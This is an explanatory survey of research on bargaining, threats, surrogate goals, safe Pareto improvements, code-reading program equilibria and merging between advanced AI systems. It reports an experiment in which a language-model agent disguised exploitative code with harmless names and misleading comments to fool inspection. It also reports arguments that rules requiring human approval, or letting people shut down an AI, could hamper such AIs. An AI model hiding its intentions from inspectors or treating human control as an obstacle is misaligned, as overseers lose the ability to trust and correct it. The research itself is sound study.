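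A policy of ignoring threats protects an agent only from rivals who know about it in time and remember it. Parfit gave an example in which two people share an island and one has a bomb that could destroy it. The bomb's owner forgets for a moment that the other ignores threats, and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit thought that it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse on this occasion.

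### Bargaining with different ideas of fairness

Yudkowsky proposed a less drastic rule for agents that disagree about what is fair. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree and otherwise get nothing. The first thinks $5 each is fair, but the second demands $6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the first player accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The second player's expected payoff is then slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more. Unlike a flat refusal, this leaves a good chance of a deal if the demand was an honest mistake or reflects a different idea of fairness.

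The rule also covers cases where both sides get something after a breakdown. Suppose a rival demands d units, its fair share is f, and it gets x if talks fail. The probability of agreeing should then be slightly below (f − x)/(d − x). In the demand game, if A thinks an even split is fair, it would accept B's demand for 60 slightly less than (50 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 80 per cent, of the time. B would then get just under 50 units on average.

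Small disagreements about fairness lead to few fights under this rule. Suppose each side thinks its fair share is 55 units, so B thinks A deserves only 45. If A demands 55, B accepts about 78 per cent of the time. If each side thinks its fair share is 70, B accepts a demand for 70 only a third of the time.

The rule harms the agent that follows it whenever a rival demands too much. If a rival demands 60 units, A expects about 34 by following the rule but would get 40 by giving in. The rule is therefore itself a commitment, and it deters only rivals that take it into account. A rival that expected A to give in may have locked in its demand before learning that A follows the rule.

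A rival could also try to influence A in the same way, by punishing A more severely the further A's idea of fairness is from its own. This would give A a reason to change its idea. Yudkowsky's answer is that sufficiently smart agents would not reward this tactic, and that a rival would gain nothing by trying to outdo them in sophistication. But superintelligences would all recognise the same tactics as illegitimate only if they already shared much of an idea of fairness. In the same discussion, Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that a good solution existed even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties that any solution should have.

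Kokotajlo became fairly optimistic during this exchange, although he still treated the problem as one of his top priorities. Aggressive commitments benefit an agent only if enough rivals are likely to yield. In the demand game, an agent stops demanding 60 once it thinks more than 40 per cent of rivals will also demand 60. AIs that learn from people may also pick up the norms against exploitation that societies have developed over a long history of such conflicts. Sceptics pointed out that people often give in to threats, so an AI that learned from them might be no better at resisting.

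### Surrogate goals

All these proposals aim to prevent a clash, while others aim to make clashes less harmful. In one such method, an agent adds a *surrogate goal*, something it did not previously care about, in the hope that threats will target this instead of its original goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the method in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann named it in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

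In Baumann's example, an agent called Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Bob, who would have threatened to kill her unless she paid, now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a harmless sphere rather than killing her.

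In the telescope example, A could come to object to B scrapping 5 units' worth of B's own ships as strongly as it objects to losing a telescope. Suppose A pays 60 per cent of the time in either case. Under the original threat, A loses 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 units on average. Under the new one, judged by its original goal, it loses only the 6 units it pays on average. B gains 4 units on average in both cases, so it has no reason to object to the change, but also none to switch to the new threat. To give B a reason to switch, A might have to care about the surrogate slightly more than about the telescope, or give in to the original threat slightly less often.

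Baumann sets out several conditions for this to work:

- The surrogate goal must not interfere with ordinary behaviour. An A that hated all scrapping of ships might waste resources on protecting them from storms. It could object only to scrapping that carries out a threat, but then it needs a reliable way to tell threats from trade.
- A threatener should not gain by attacking both goals at once. Bob might add the sphere to his death threat to put more pressure on Alice. Baumann suggests a surrogate that gets worse without limit, such as a sphere that Alice hates more the larger it is, so that Bob can raise the stakes without threatening her life.
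- The threatener must believe that the goal is real. Once Alice has changed, she would rather keep her new weakness secret, so it is easier for her to announce the change beforehand. AI systems might be able to prove it by letting others run accurate simulations of them.
- Threats should become neither more nor less attractive. If they become more attractive, Alice will face more of them. If they become less attractive, threateners may punish her for making the change, and they would aim this punishment at her original goal.

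The condition that threats stay equally attractive is hard to meet because circumstances change. For example, a new mining technique could make platinum spheres much easier to produce. The target may also not know how hard each threat would be for a particular threatener to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines the case in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose by going ahead, for instance through damage to its reputation.

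Suppose B would lose either 5 units or 3 by wrecking the telescope, and A does not know which. If B would lose 5 units by carrying out the surrogate threat, a B that can wreck the telescope for a loss of 3 will keep threatening the telescope. If A chooses a surrogate threat that B would lose only 3 units by carrying out, both kinds of B may be willing to switch. But a B that would have lost 5 units then profits from making threats whenever A is more than 23 per cent likely to give in, down from 33 per cent. A has to accept either more threats or some threats against what it really cares about.

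Yudkowsky, who had independently considered a similar idea, objected that the new goals would not be stable. If Alice truly hates platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect herself from threats to make them, so she might add another surrogate goal or remove the first. Baumann replied that Alice could also care about keeping her modified goals, though he was not sure this was a satisfactory solution.

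### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni and colleagues define it as a function that turns each pair of programs into a new pair that never gives either side less than the old one, and gives at least one side more in at least one case. The word "safe" refers to the guarantee that neither side loses out, which an ordinary peace proposal might lack even if it benefits both sides on average.

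For example, A and B could bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, settle the dispute by the kind of simulated war mentioned in the previous section. This has an advantage over methods that depend on a shared bargaining solution, because the two sides do not have to agree on what is fair.

DiGiovanni and colleagues study programs that renegotiate. Such a program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If the result would be wasteful, it checks whether both programs would accept the same improvement. If they would, it switches to that improvement. Otherwise, it follows its original program. If both sides do this, neither can end up worse off than under the original programs.

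The two sides might still insist on different improvements, which would recreate the bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each side the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the demand game, the efficient outcomes are (60, 40) and (40, 60), so the Pareto meet minimum is (40, 40). They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each side always expects to do at least as well if it uses a program that guarantees it this much. A does not expect a worse deal from being willing to fall back on 40, because no efficient outcome gives it less.

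The guarantee is worth little to a party if some efficient outcome is terrible for it. If A and B could divide the 100 units in any way, including (0, 100), A's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome would be zero, which is less than it would get from a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no stronger guarantee holds in general. When the parties' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs under which they fail to improve on the Pareto meet minimum, even if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

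The proof assumes that the players choose their programs at the same time, can read each other's code precisely, and do not expect rivals to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni notes that a rival might set its demands by a crude test, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. His unpublished work suggests that simultaneous choice is not essential, but he still wants to check this. It can also be computationally hard even to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show this in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* for some settings where others can verify commitments only afterwards.

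### Why demands must not rise

The guarantee compares outcomes under the same original strategies. But agents that know a clash will be less harmful may choose more aggressive strategies, much as insured people may take more risks. Suppose a safe Pareto improvement raises each side's payoff from a clash in the demand game from 10 units to 30. A now expects 60p + 30(1 − p) from demanding 60, which is more than 40 whenever p is above 1/3, compared with 0.6 before the change.

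This can leave both sides worse off. Suppose each thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to be modest. Before the change, each expected 35 units from demanding 60, so both demanded 40 and got it. After the change, each expects 45 from demanding 60, so both demand 60 and each gets 30.

If both sides know the odds and choose at random in equilibrium, they gain nothing from making clashes milder. Before the change, each demands 60 units with probability 0.4, so they clash 16 per cent of the time. Afterwards, each demands 60 with probability two thirds, so they clash 44 per cent of the time. Each expects 40 units in both cases, because the increase in clashes cancels out the benefit of making them milder.

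If a clash leaves each side with 40, as the Pareto meet minimum would, demanding 60 carries no risk against a rival that also uses the method. Both sides would then demand 60 every time and receive 40. But against a rival that does not use the method, demanding 60 could still lead to a fight that leaves each side with 10.

A rival that foresees this will agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if its agreement does not lead to higher demands. DiGiovanni considers two ways to make this condition precise. *Participation independence* requires A to make the same demands whether or not B takes part. *Foreknowledge independence* also requires that A would have made the same demands if it had known in advance that B would not take part. Suppose A expects B to take part and demands 60 units. If A still demands 60 when B declines, but would have demanded only 50 had it known B would decline, it satisfies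 participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

It may matter whether an AI adopts a surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. An AI that adopts the goal before deciding what to demand has something to lose from the threats it will face, so it has a reason to be careful. If a predecessor sets the demands first, knowing that its successor will bear the threats, the predecessor has less reason to be careful.

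DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AIs might rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might adopt the seemingly prudent rule that its AI cannot change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. One critic of the research agenda asked why powerful AIs would not work this out for themselves. They might, but a commitment made by a less capable predecessor could still prevent a superintelligence from using a method it understood perfectly.

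### An experiment with language models

The first experiment on surrogate goals in language models dates from April 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

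The models needed careful instructions before the test. Some tended never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The instructions therefore explained that giving in is sometimes rational and told the models to ignore threats that would not harm the user.

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods. In the simplest, they explained surrogate goals in a prompt and asked the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples) to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. The third method used up to three separate requests. A model first checked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote this as an ordinary threat and then responded to the rewritten version. The fourth method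 used the same steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method deals with the problem of changed demands. The model that decides whether to give in is shown only an ordinary threat, so the harmlessness of the real threat cannot make it bolder. If the detection and rewriting are perfect, the model is as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to an ordinary one.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated how often a model gave in by sampling 20 responses to each version of a scenario. They measured success by the squared difference between the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat and the original probability of giving in to the ordinary threat. With only 20 samples, estimates of two equal probabilities will usually differ slightly, so they subtracted the amount that chance alone would add on average. On this scale, 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference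 of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the responses best, the three-step method was nearly as good, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

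The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the models on 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly over 5 points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The change with the simple prompt exceeded 10 points when models had to answer without reasoning first. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's.

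These results show that a simple arrangement can make a model treat harmless threats like harmful ones in short written scenarios. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they could only give in or refuse. A real target might also call the police or run its own advertisements, and it is not obvious what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. More importantly, the experiment tested only the target, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, switch to the harmless threat, or demand more. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

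## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Several of the methods in the previous section, such as programs that renegotiate, work only if A and B can read each other's code. Reading code can also make cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where A and B would otherwise raid each other however intelligent they were. Researchers have proved this for small programs written for the purpose. Whether it would hold for superintelligences depends on their ability to understand each other's code and be sure that it was the code running.

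### Predicting an equal

Suppose A must choose one of two mines to attack, and B must choose one to defend. A wants to attack the undefended mine, and B wants to defend the mine under attack. If A contained a complete working model of B, it could run the model and attack the mine B would leave undefended. But B's choice depends on its prediction of A, so the model of B would have to contain a model of A, which would contain another model of B, and so on without end. No finite machine can hold this endless series of models. Even if one could, A's and B's predictions could not both be right, because each agent would use its prediction to make the other's false.

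A similar difficulty arises when players learn about each other by watching. A Bayesian agent assigns a starting probability to each hypothesis about its rival's behaviour and adjusts these as evidence comes in. Its beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if it gives the rival's real strategy a probability above zero from the start. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and each plays the best reply to its beliefs. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about that same set.

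Small sets that contain their own best replies are easy to find. One example is the set of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the rival defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. But if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, the best reply may be outside it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, found a set that contains every strategy a computer could follow, as well as the best replies.

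Their solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. For example, it can answer whether a program will output 1 with a probability above one half. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below one half, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly one half. Suppose a program uses the oracle to find which output it is more likely to give, then gives the other one. Any fixed answer from the oracle would be wrong. If the oracle answers at random with even odds, the program gives each output half the time, and neither answer is wrong. In the contest over the two mines, A and B would each choose at random with even odds, which is the Nash equilibrium.

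No computer can calculate a reflective oracle's answers exactly. A program can produce approximations that eventually settle on them, but it cannot tell when they have settled. Leike and colleagues also showed that a grain of truth is not enough if the agents do not know what game they are playing. In their example, one agent wins a round if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but neither tries because each starts out almost certain that it would never win again if it did. Agents that sometimes act on a hypothesis drawn at random avoid this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) improves the proofs and adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

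These results remove a logical obstacle to equally capable agents reasoning about one another, but prediction alone does not produce cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raiding is A's best choice whatever it predicts B will do. That can change only if B's choice depends on what it finds in A's code.

### Programs that recognise copies

Suppose A and B each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's code and then raids or holds back. As before, each side gets 50 units if both hold back and 20 if both raid. If only one raids, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. Tennenholtz (2004) called a set of programs that read one another's code a *program equilibrium* if no owner could gain by replacing only its own program.

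The simplest cooperative program holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own, and raids otherwise. If both sides submit it, each gets 50 units. If B submits anything else, A's program raids and B gets at most 20, so B has no reason to switch. A does not need to trust B, because the program protects A whatever B submits.

Such cooperation is easily lost. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change what the program does but makes the two programs raid each other. A could give its program a list of acceptable programs, but it would have to know in advance which ones belonged on the list.

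### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a more flexible program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will hold back against it, holds back if it finds one, and raids otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can describe programs because any code can be written as a number. As long as these axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never holds back against a program that raids it.

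The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each holds back only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual raiding both seem consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles which one occurs. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that amounts to "if S has a proof, then P is true". Suppose that S has a proof. The system can then also prove that S has a proof, and by combining the two it can prove P. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This shows that if S has a proof, P is true, which is what S states. The argument is therefore a proof of S, and since S has a proof, P is true.

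Now let P be the statement that A's FairBot holds back against B's, and Q the statement that B's holds back against A's. The proof that they cooperate runs as follows:

1. From A's code, if Q has a proof, then P is true. From B's code, if P has a proof, then Q is true.
2. Therefore, if P and Q both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "P and Q" yields a proof of each.
4. Therefore, if "P and Q" has a proof, "P and Q" is true.
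5. By Löb's theorem, "P and Q" has a proof.

Each FairBot finds such a proof and holds back. The same reasoning does not lead to mutual raiding, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and raids only when its search fails. A different program might raid if it can prove that its opponent will raid, and otherwise hold back. By the same five steps, two such programs always raid each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's.

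Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and often even if they use different systems of axioms. A real program cannot search infinitely many proofs, but a version of FairBot that checks all proofs up to a fixed length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

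FairBot also holds back against a program that always holds back, even though it could get 70 units by raiding. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and compare such an opponent to a cold virus, which nobody feels obliged to repay for not making them sicker. Their alternative, PrudentBot, holds back only if it can prove both that its opponent will hold back against it and that its opponent would raid a program that always raids. The second proof requires an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot could not rule out FairBot finding a false proof that a program that always raids will hold back.

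The table gives the units that A receives with each program.

| A's program | B accepts only copies | B uses FairBot | B uses PrudentBot | B always holds back | B always raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepts only copies** | 50 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| **FairBot** | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| **PrudentBot** | 20 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but no program does best against every opponent. For example, B could submit a program that holds back against everything except PrudentBot. B can reward or punish any feature of A's code, however arbitrary, which gives it another way to make threats.

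### Simulating the opponent

Running a program is often easier than proving something about it. But if A's program simulates B's, and B's simulates A's, neither simulation ever finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability, such as 5 per cent, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation.

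If A and B both submit this program, each level of simulation has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain is about 1/0.05, or 20, levels long on average. The last program holds back and each of the others copies the move of the one below it, so A and B always cooperate. If B instead submits a program that always raids, A holds back only 5 per cent of the time, and B gets 0.05 × 70 + 0.95 × 20 = 22.5 units on average, compared with 50 for cooperating.

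This assumes that B's program cannot tell a simulation from the real decision. If it could, it would hold back in A's simulation and raid in reality, and B would get 70. In the formal model, the program receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. A superintelligence might notice small differences, such as how much time it has or whether its actions have their usual effects.

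The method also works poorly with more than two players. If each program must simulate two others, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, so the tenth level has over 600 simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends the approach to larger groups, but the programs still cannot reach some outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

A and B might well choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot. Oesterheld's program does not cooperate with a variant of PrudentBot, presumably because it sometimes holds back against programs that always raid and so fails PrudentBot's second test.

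### Revealing secrets conditionally

FairBot addresses rivals' inability to commit, but they may also fight because one of them has a secret. Suppose A has found a flaw in B's software that raises A's chance of winning a war over 100 units from 50 to 80 per cent, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A now expects 70 units from war. B still thinks the odds are even, so it expects 40 and will offer A at most 60. If A proves the flaw exists, B will repair it. If A says nothing, they fight, and B gets 10 units on average.

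DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) studied *conditional disclosure*, in which a program reveals private information only if the other side's program is bound to respond in an agreed way. B could submit a program that gives A a share based on the true odds if A proves that it has an advantage, and that keeps the proof from the rest of B until the division is final. A's program would check that B's code does this before revealing anything. They could then divide the output 80 to 20, leaving each 10 units better off than in a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, such programs can support outcomes that waste nothing even when both sides start with private information.

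The proof shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that A and B will reach it. Any division that gives A between 70 and 90 units would be better for both than war, so they still have to agree on one. The secret must also be something that A can prove. A flaw in software is easy to demonstrate, but B might have no way to prove how much a war would harm it.

Other problems arise outside the exchange itself. B might start looking for the flaw as soon as A shows interest, as with the earlier offer to check A's secret. Rewarding A for its discoveries also encourages it to search for more. And B's promise covers only the program that makes it, so A must be sure that the proof cannot reach the rest of B's domain by another route.

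### Whether A can rely on the code it reads

B could show A a FairBot and then run a program that raids. Barasz and colleagues accept that their assumption of perfectly reliable code exchange is artificial. If A thinks B's code is genuine with probability s, it expects 50s + 10(1 − s) units from submitting a FairBot and 20 from submitting a raider. The FairBot is therefore better if s is above 25 per cent, which seems to leave room for a good deal of doubt.

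However, B chooses whether to cheat. It gets 50 units by being honest, 70 by cheating undetected, and 20 if A detects the fraud and raids too. B therefore does better on average by cheating unless A would detect it more than 40 per cent of the time. The required detection rate would be much higher if one successful raid could give B control of A's whole domain. As a safeguard, A and B could run both programs on a machine that they built together and that neither can alter, which is a small step towards building a joint successor. But even a genuine program binds only the machines it controls, so B could use delegates elsewhere to raid A's mines whatever the program's output.

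Understanding the code may be harder than authenticating it. FairBot is a few lines long and written so that others can prove things about it, but a large neural network's behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings, from which nobody can yet derive reliable guarantees. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, suggest that AI agents could act through ordinary programs that others can inspect and test. This would work for decisions that a short program can make, such as whether to send 50 units of steel on a certain date. It would be much harder for a promise like "I will not weaken you", because a program to recognise every breach might have to be nearly as complex as the AI itself.

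A can simulate B by running B's network, without having to understand it. But B would have to give A a working copy of itself. A could then run the copy millions of times to look for secrets or weaknesses, and might learn far more than whether B planned to raid. Transparency also does not guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 experiment by Hutter in which agents trained by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

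### Choosing among program equilibria

Even if A and B can read and trust each other's code, they may want different equilibria. Two programs that always raid are also in equilibrium, since neither side would gain by replacing its own. Other equilibria are lopsided. Suppose A's program always holds back and B's raids half the time, but each always raids if the other side isn't running the expected code. A gets 30 units on average and B gets 60. Either side would get at most 20 by switching programs, so neither would switch.

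B prefers this arrangement to an even split, and A prefers the even split. If A submits a program that accepts only the even split, and B submits one that accepts only the lopsided arrangement, both programs raid. Mutual transparency has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a bargaining problem much like Chicken. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot do the same to other games, and they leave the resulting conflicts as an open problem. Safe Pareto improvements could make a clash less harmful, but they would not settle which equilibrium to choose.

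### Reading programs in practice

Early attempts at program analysis in tournaments went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's source code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The organisers of a tournament the following year instead provided a safe way to simulate opponents. Hobbyists wrote these programs, so the results show how hard it was at the time to analyse unfamiliar code automatically, but little about what a superintelligence could do.

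Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. It was still right 84 per cent of the time when they replaced almost every name with a meaningless string, so its accuracy did not depend only on recognising famous strategies by name. The weaker Mistral Small scored 40 per cent on the original code when it had to answer at once and 80 per cent when it reasoned first. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

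The question was easier than the one A would need to answer about B, because predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator does not involve the circular reasoning that arises when two conditional programs meet. A 12 per cent error rate would also be dangerous if B could search for programs that A misreads.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times, and each time their programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one, and the programs could also read each other while running. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive whenever it helped. They repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing.

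All three kinds of agent generally scored best against the cooperative ones. The other two kinds exploited them only moderately, and instructions to deceive brought no large advantage. The programs examined their opponents' code most at the first meeting and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat works without access to code, so repetition may explain much of the cooperation.

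Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used a game in which players collect coloured coins and can harm an opponent by taking coins of its colour. They then calculated which kinds of agent would spread if higher-scoring kinds became more common. In the coin game, agents that maximised their own score displaced the cooperative and deceptive agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative and the deceptive agents could each form a stable population. Cooperation based on readable code may thus depend on how easily a short program can express a good cooperative strategy.

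One deceptive agent in the coin game shows how a rival might defeat inspection. It worked out that its opponent always chose coins by a simple rule, and planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and exploit it. It also planned to use harmless-looking function names, copy helper functions from the opponent's code, and add comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of the simple rule. The finished program kept the search for exploitable moves and some of the harmless names. A careful reader could still have worked out what it did, but a superintelligence could presumably hide its intentions far better.

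A smaller experiment tested the recognition of similar programs more directly. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with programs like themselves, and these programs played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, 85.5 per cent of all moves were cooperative. After a round in which both programs cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the instructions suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so it is unclear how much the programs relied on similarity.

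### Strategies written in ordinary language

Glass replaced code with short documents in plain English. In each round, one player, the dictator, had 60 units and could either keep them all or share them equally with the recipient. The dictator's document could make this decision depend on the recipient's document. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge with no stake in the result, read both documents and applied the dictator's strategy.

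Glass ran a tournament in which each of nine strategies acted as dictator towards all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions. Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. Generous, which always shares, scored 48.08, and Selfish, which always takes, came last with 40.43. Two other models judged the same pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the original decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78, so the results depended little on which model judged.

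They depended heavily on how the players valued the units. Glass used the logarithm of one plus the number of units, so each further unit was worth less than the one before. Sharing then lowered the dictator's score by about 0.68 points and raised the recipient's by about 3.43. If value were simply proportional to the number of units, as it is for A's telescopes and B's ships, sharing would create no surplus. In that case, Glass found that Selfish did as well as the best conditional strategies in a simulated population.

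When Mirror meets itself, its document allows both sharing and taking. Two outcomes also seemed possible when FairBot met itself, but Löb's theorem determines which one occurs. Mirror's document contains nothing that decides between sharing and taking, so the judge had to choose. It chose sharing, apparently because it read the strategy as cooperative in spirit. A and B would have no judge unless they agreed on one. The judge also applied every document as written, so no player could promise to share and then take.

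Some of the strategies that performed best still punished each other. One, which Glass called Cooperation coalition, refuses to share with anyone who is generous to selfish players, because such generosity rewards selfishness. Another, Chivalry, refuses to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional cooperator such as Generous. Although both share with Mirror, they take from each other because their rules differ on how to treat Generous. Each can read the other's document perfectly, but seeing this difference gives neither a reason to change its own rule.

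## Merging two goals into one

Agents that can read each other's code may still clash, because each keeps its own goal. *Merging* removes the difference in goals by replacing the two optimisers with one that pursues an agreed combination. In the industrial network, A and B would build a successor, C, that values both telescopes and ships. They would hand it the mines, factories, power stations and data centre, and then shut down.

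A merger replaces A and B with a single optimiser that values both telescopes and ships. A treaty or a trade leaves both optimisers in place. Under a treaty, each can still consider breaking it, and a trade only moves things such as steel or schedules between them. In a conquest, one side's goal stops counting. If A captured all of B's machines and rebuilt them to serve telescopes, a single optimiser would remain, but it would give ships no weight. The line between merger and conquest is not sharp, since a merger that gave ships almost no weight would be close to a surrender. Nobody has merged two AI systems in this sense, so the case for and against it rests on argument and proof.

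### The case for merging

In a 2008 mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai compared AIs to companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side hides information. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside an organisation pursue their own interests. Dai argued that merging AIs would avoid agency costs because the successor they built would pursue their combined goal. The two AIs would need to check the successor only once, while building it. He thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

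Merging could bring large gains. Suppose a telescope and a ship normally take one unit of output each, but every year one of the two, with even odds, takes only half a unit. If A and B each keep 50 units, A builds 50 telescopes in a bad year and 100 in a good one, or 75 on average. If C values telescopes and ships equally, it uses all 100 units on whichever takes half a unit that year. It therefore builds 200 telescopes in half of all years, an average of 100 a year, and the same number of ships. A and B could arrange this by treaty, but every year one of them would have to hand over all its output and trust the other to do the same later.

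Dai's argument depends on three assumptions, each open to challenge: that an AI's goal can be isolated, that both sides can verify the successor, and that they can agree on how much weight each goal gets.

Today's AI systems are neural networks, which contain no separate utility function to copy into a successor. A forum question from 2023, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, objects that merging such systems' goals may be no easier than merging people's, and compares AIs reading each other's code to people studying each other's brain scans. Supporters of merging reply that an AI could find the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, without having to write its goal as a formula, and that the successor C could average the evaluations of two such parts. They add that AIs able to separate their goals in this way would merge and outcompete any that could not. But averaging works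 only if both parts can evaluate the same description of the world, and A and B may represent it quite differently. The argument about competition also holds only if having separable goals doesn't make an AI much less capable.

To verify the successor, C, A and B could agree on a design, build it at a site that both watch, and transfer their resources gradually, so that cheating at any one step gains little. The final step, in which A and B both shut down, is harder to verify because neither can easily prove that it has no hidden copy or secret factory. Watching the construction also may not show them what goal C will pursue. If they have to train C, it might learn a goal that only resembles the agreed one.

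Human control could also hinder merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai noted that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly cannot merge with one that does not. The second AI would give its resources to a successor whose goal outsiders could rewrite. If merging is a big advantage, this makes controllable AIs less competitive. Dai also thought that merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That undermines the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AIs would protect people's property because they relied on the same laws.

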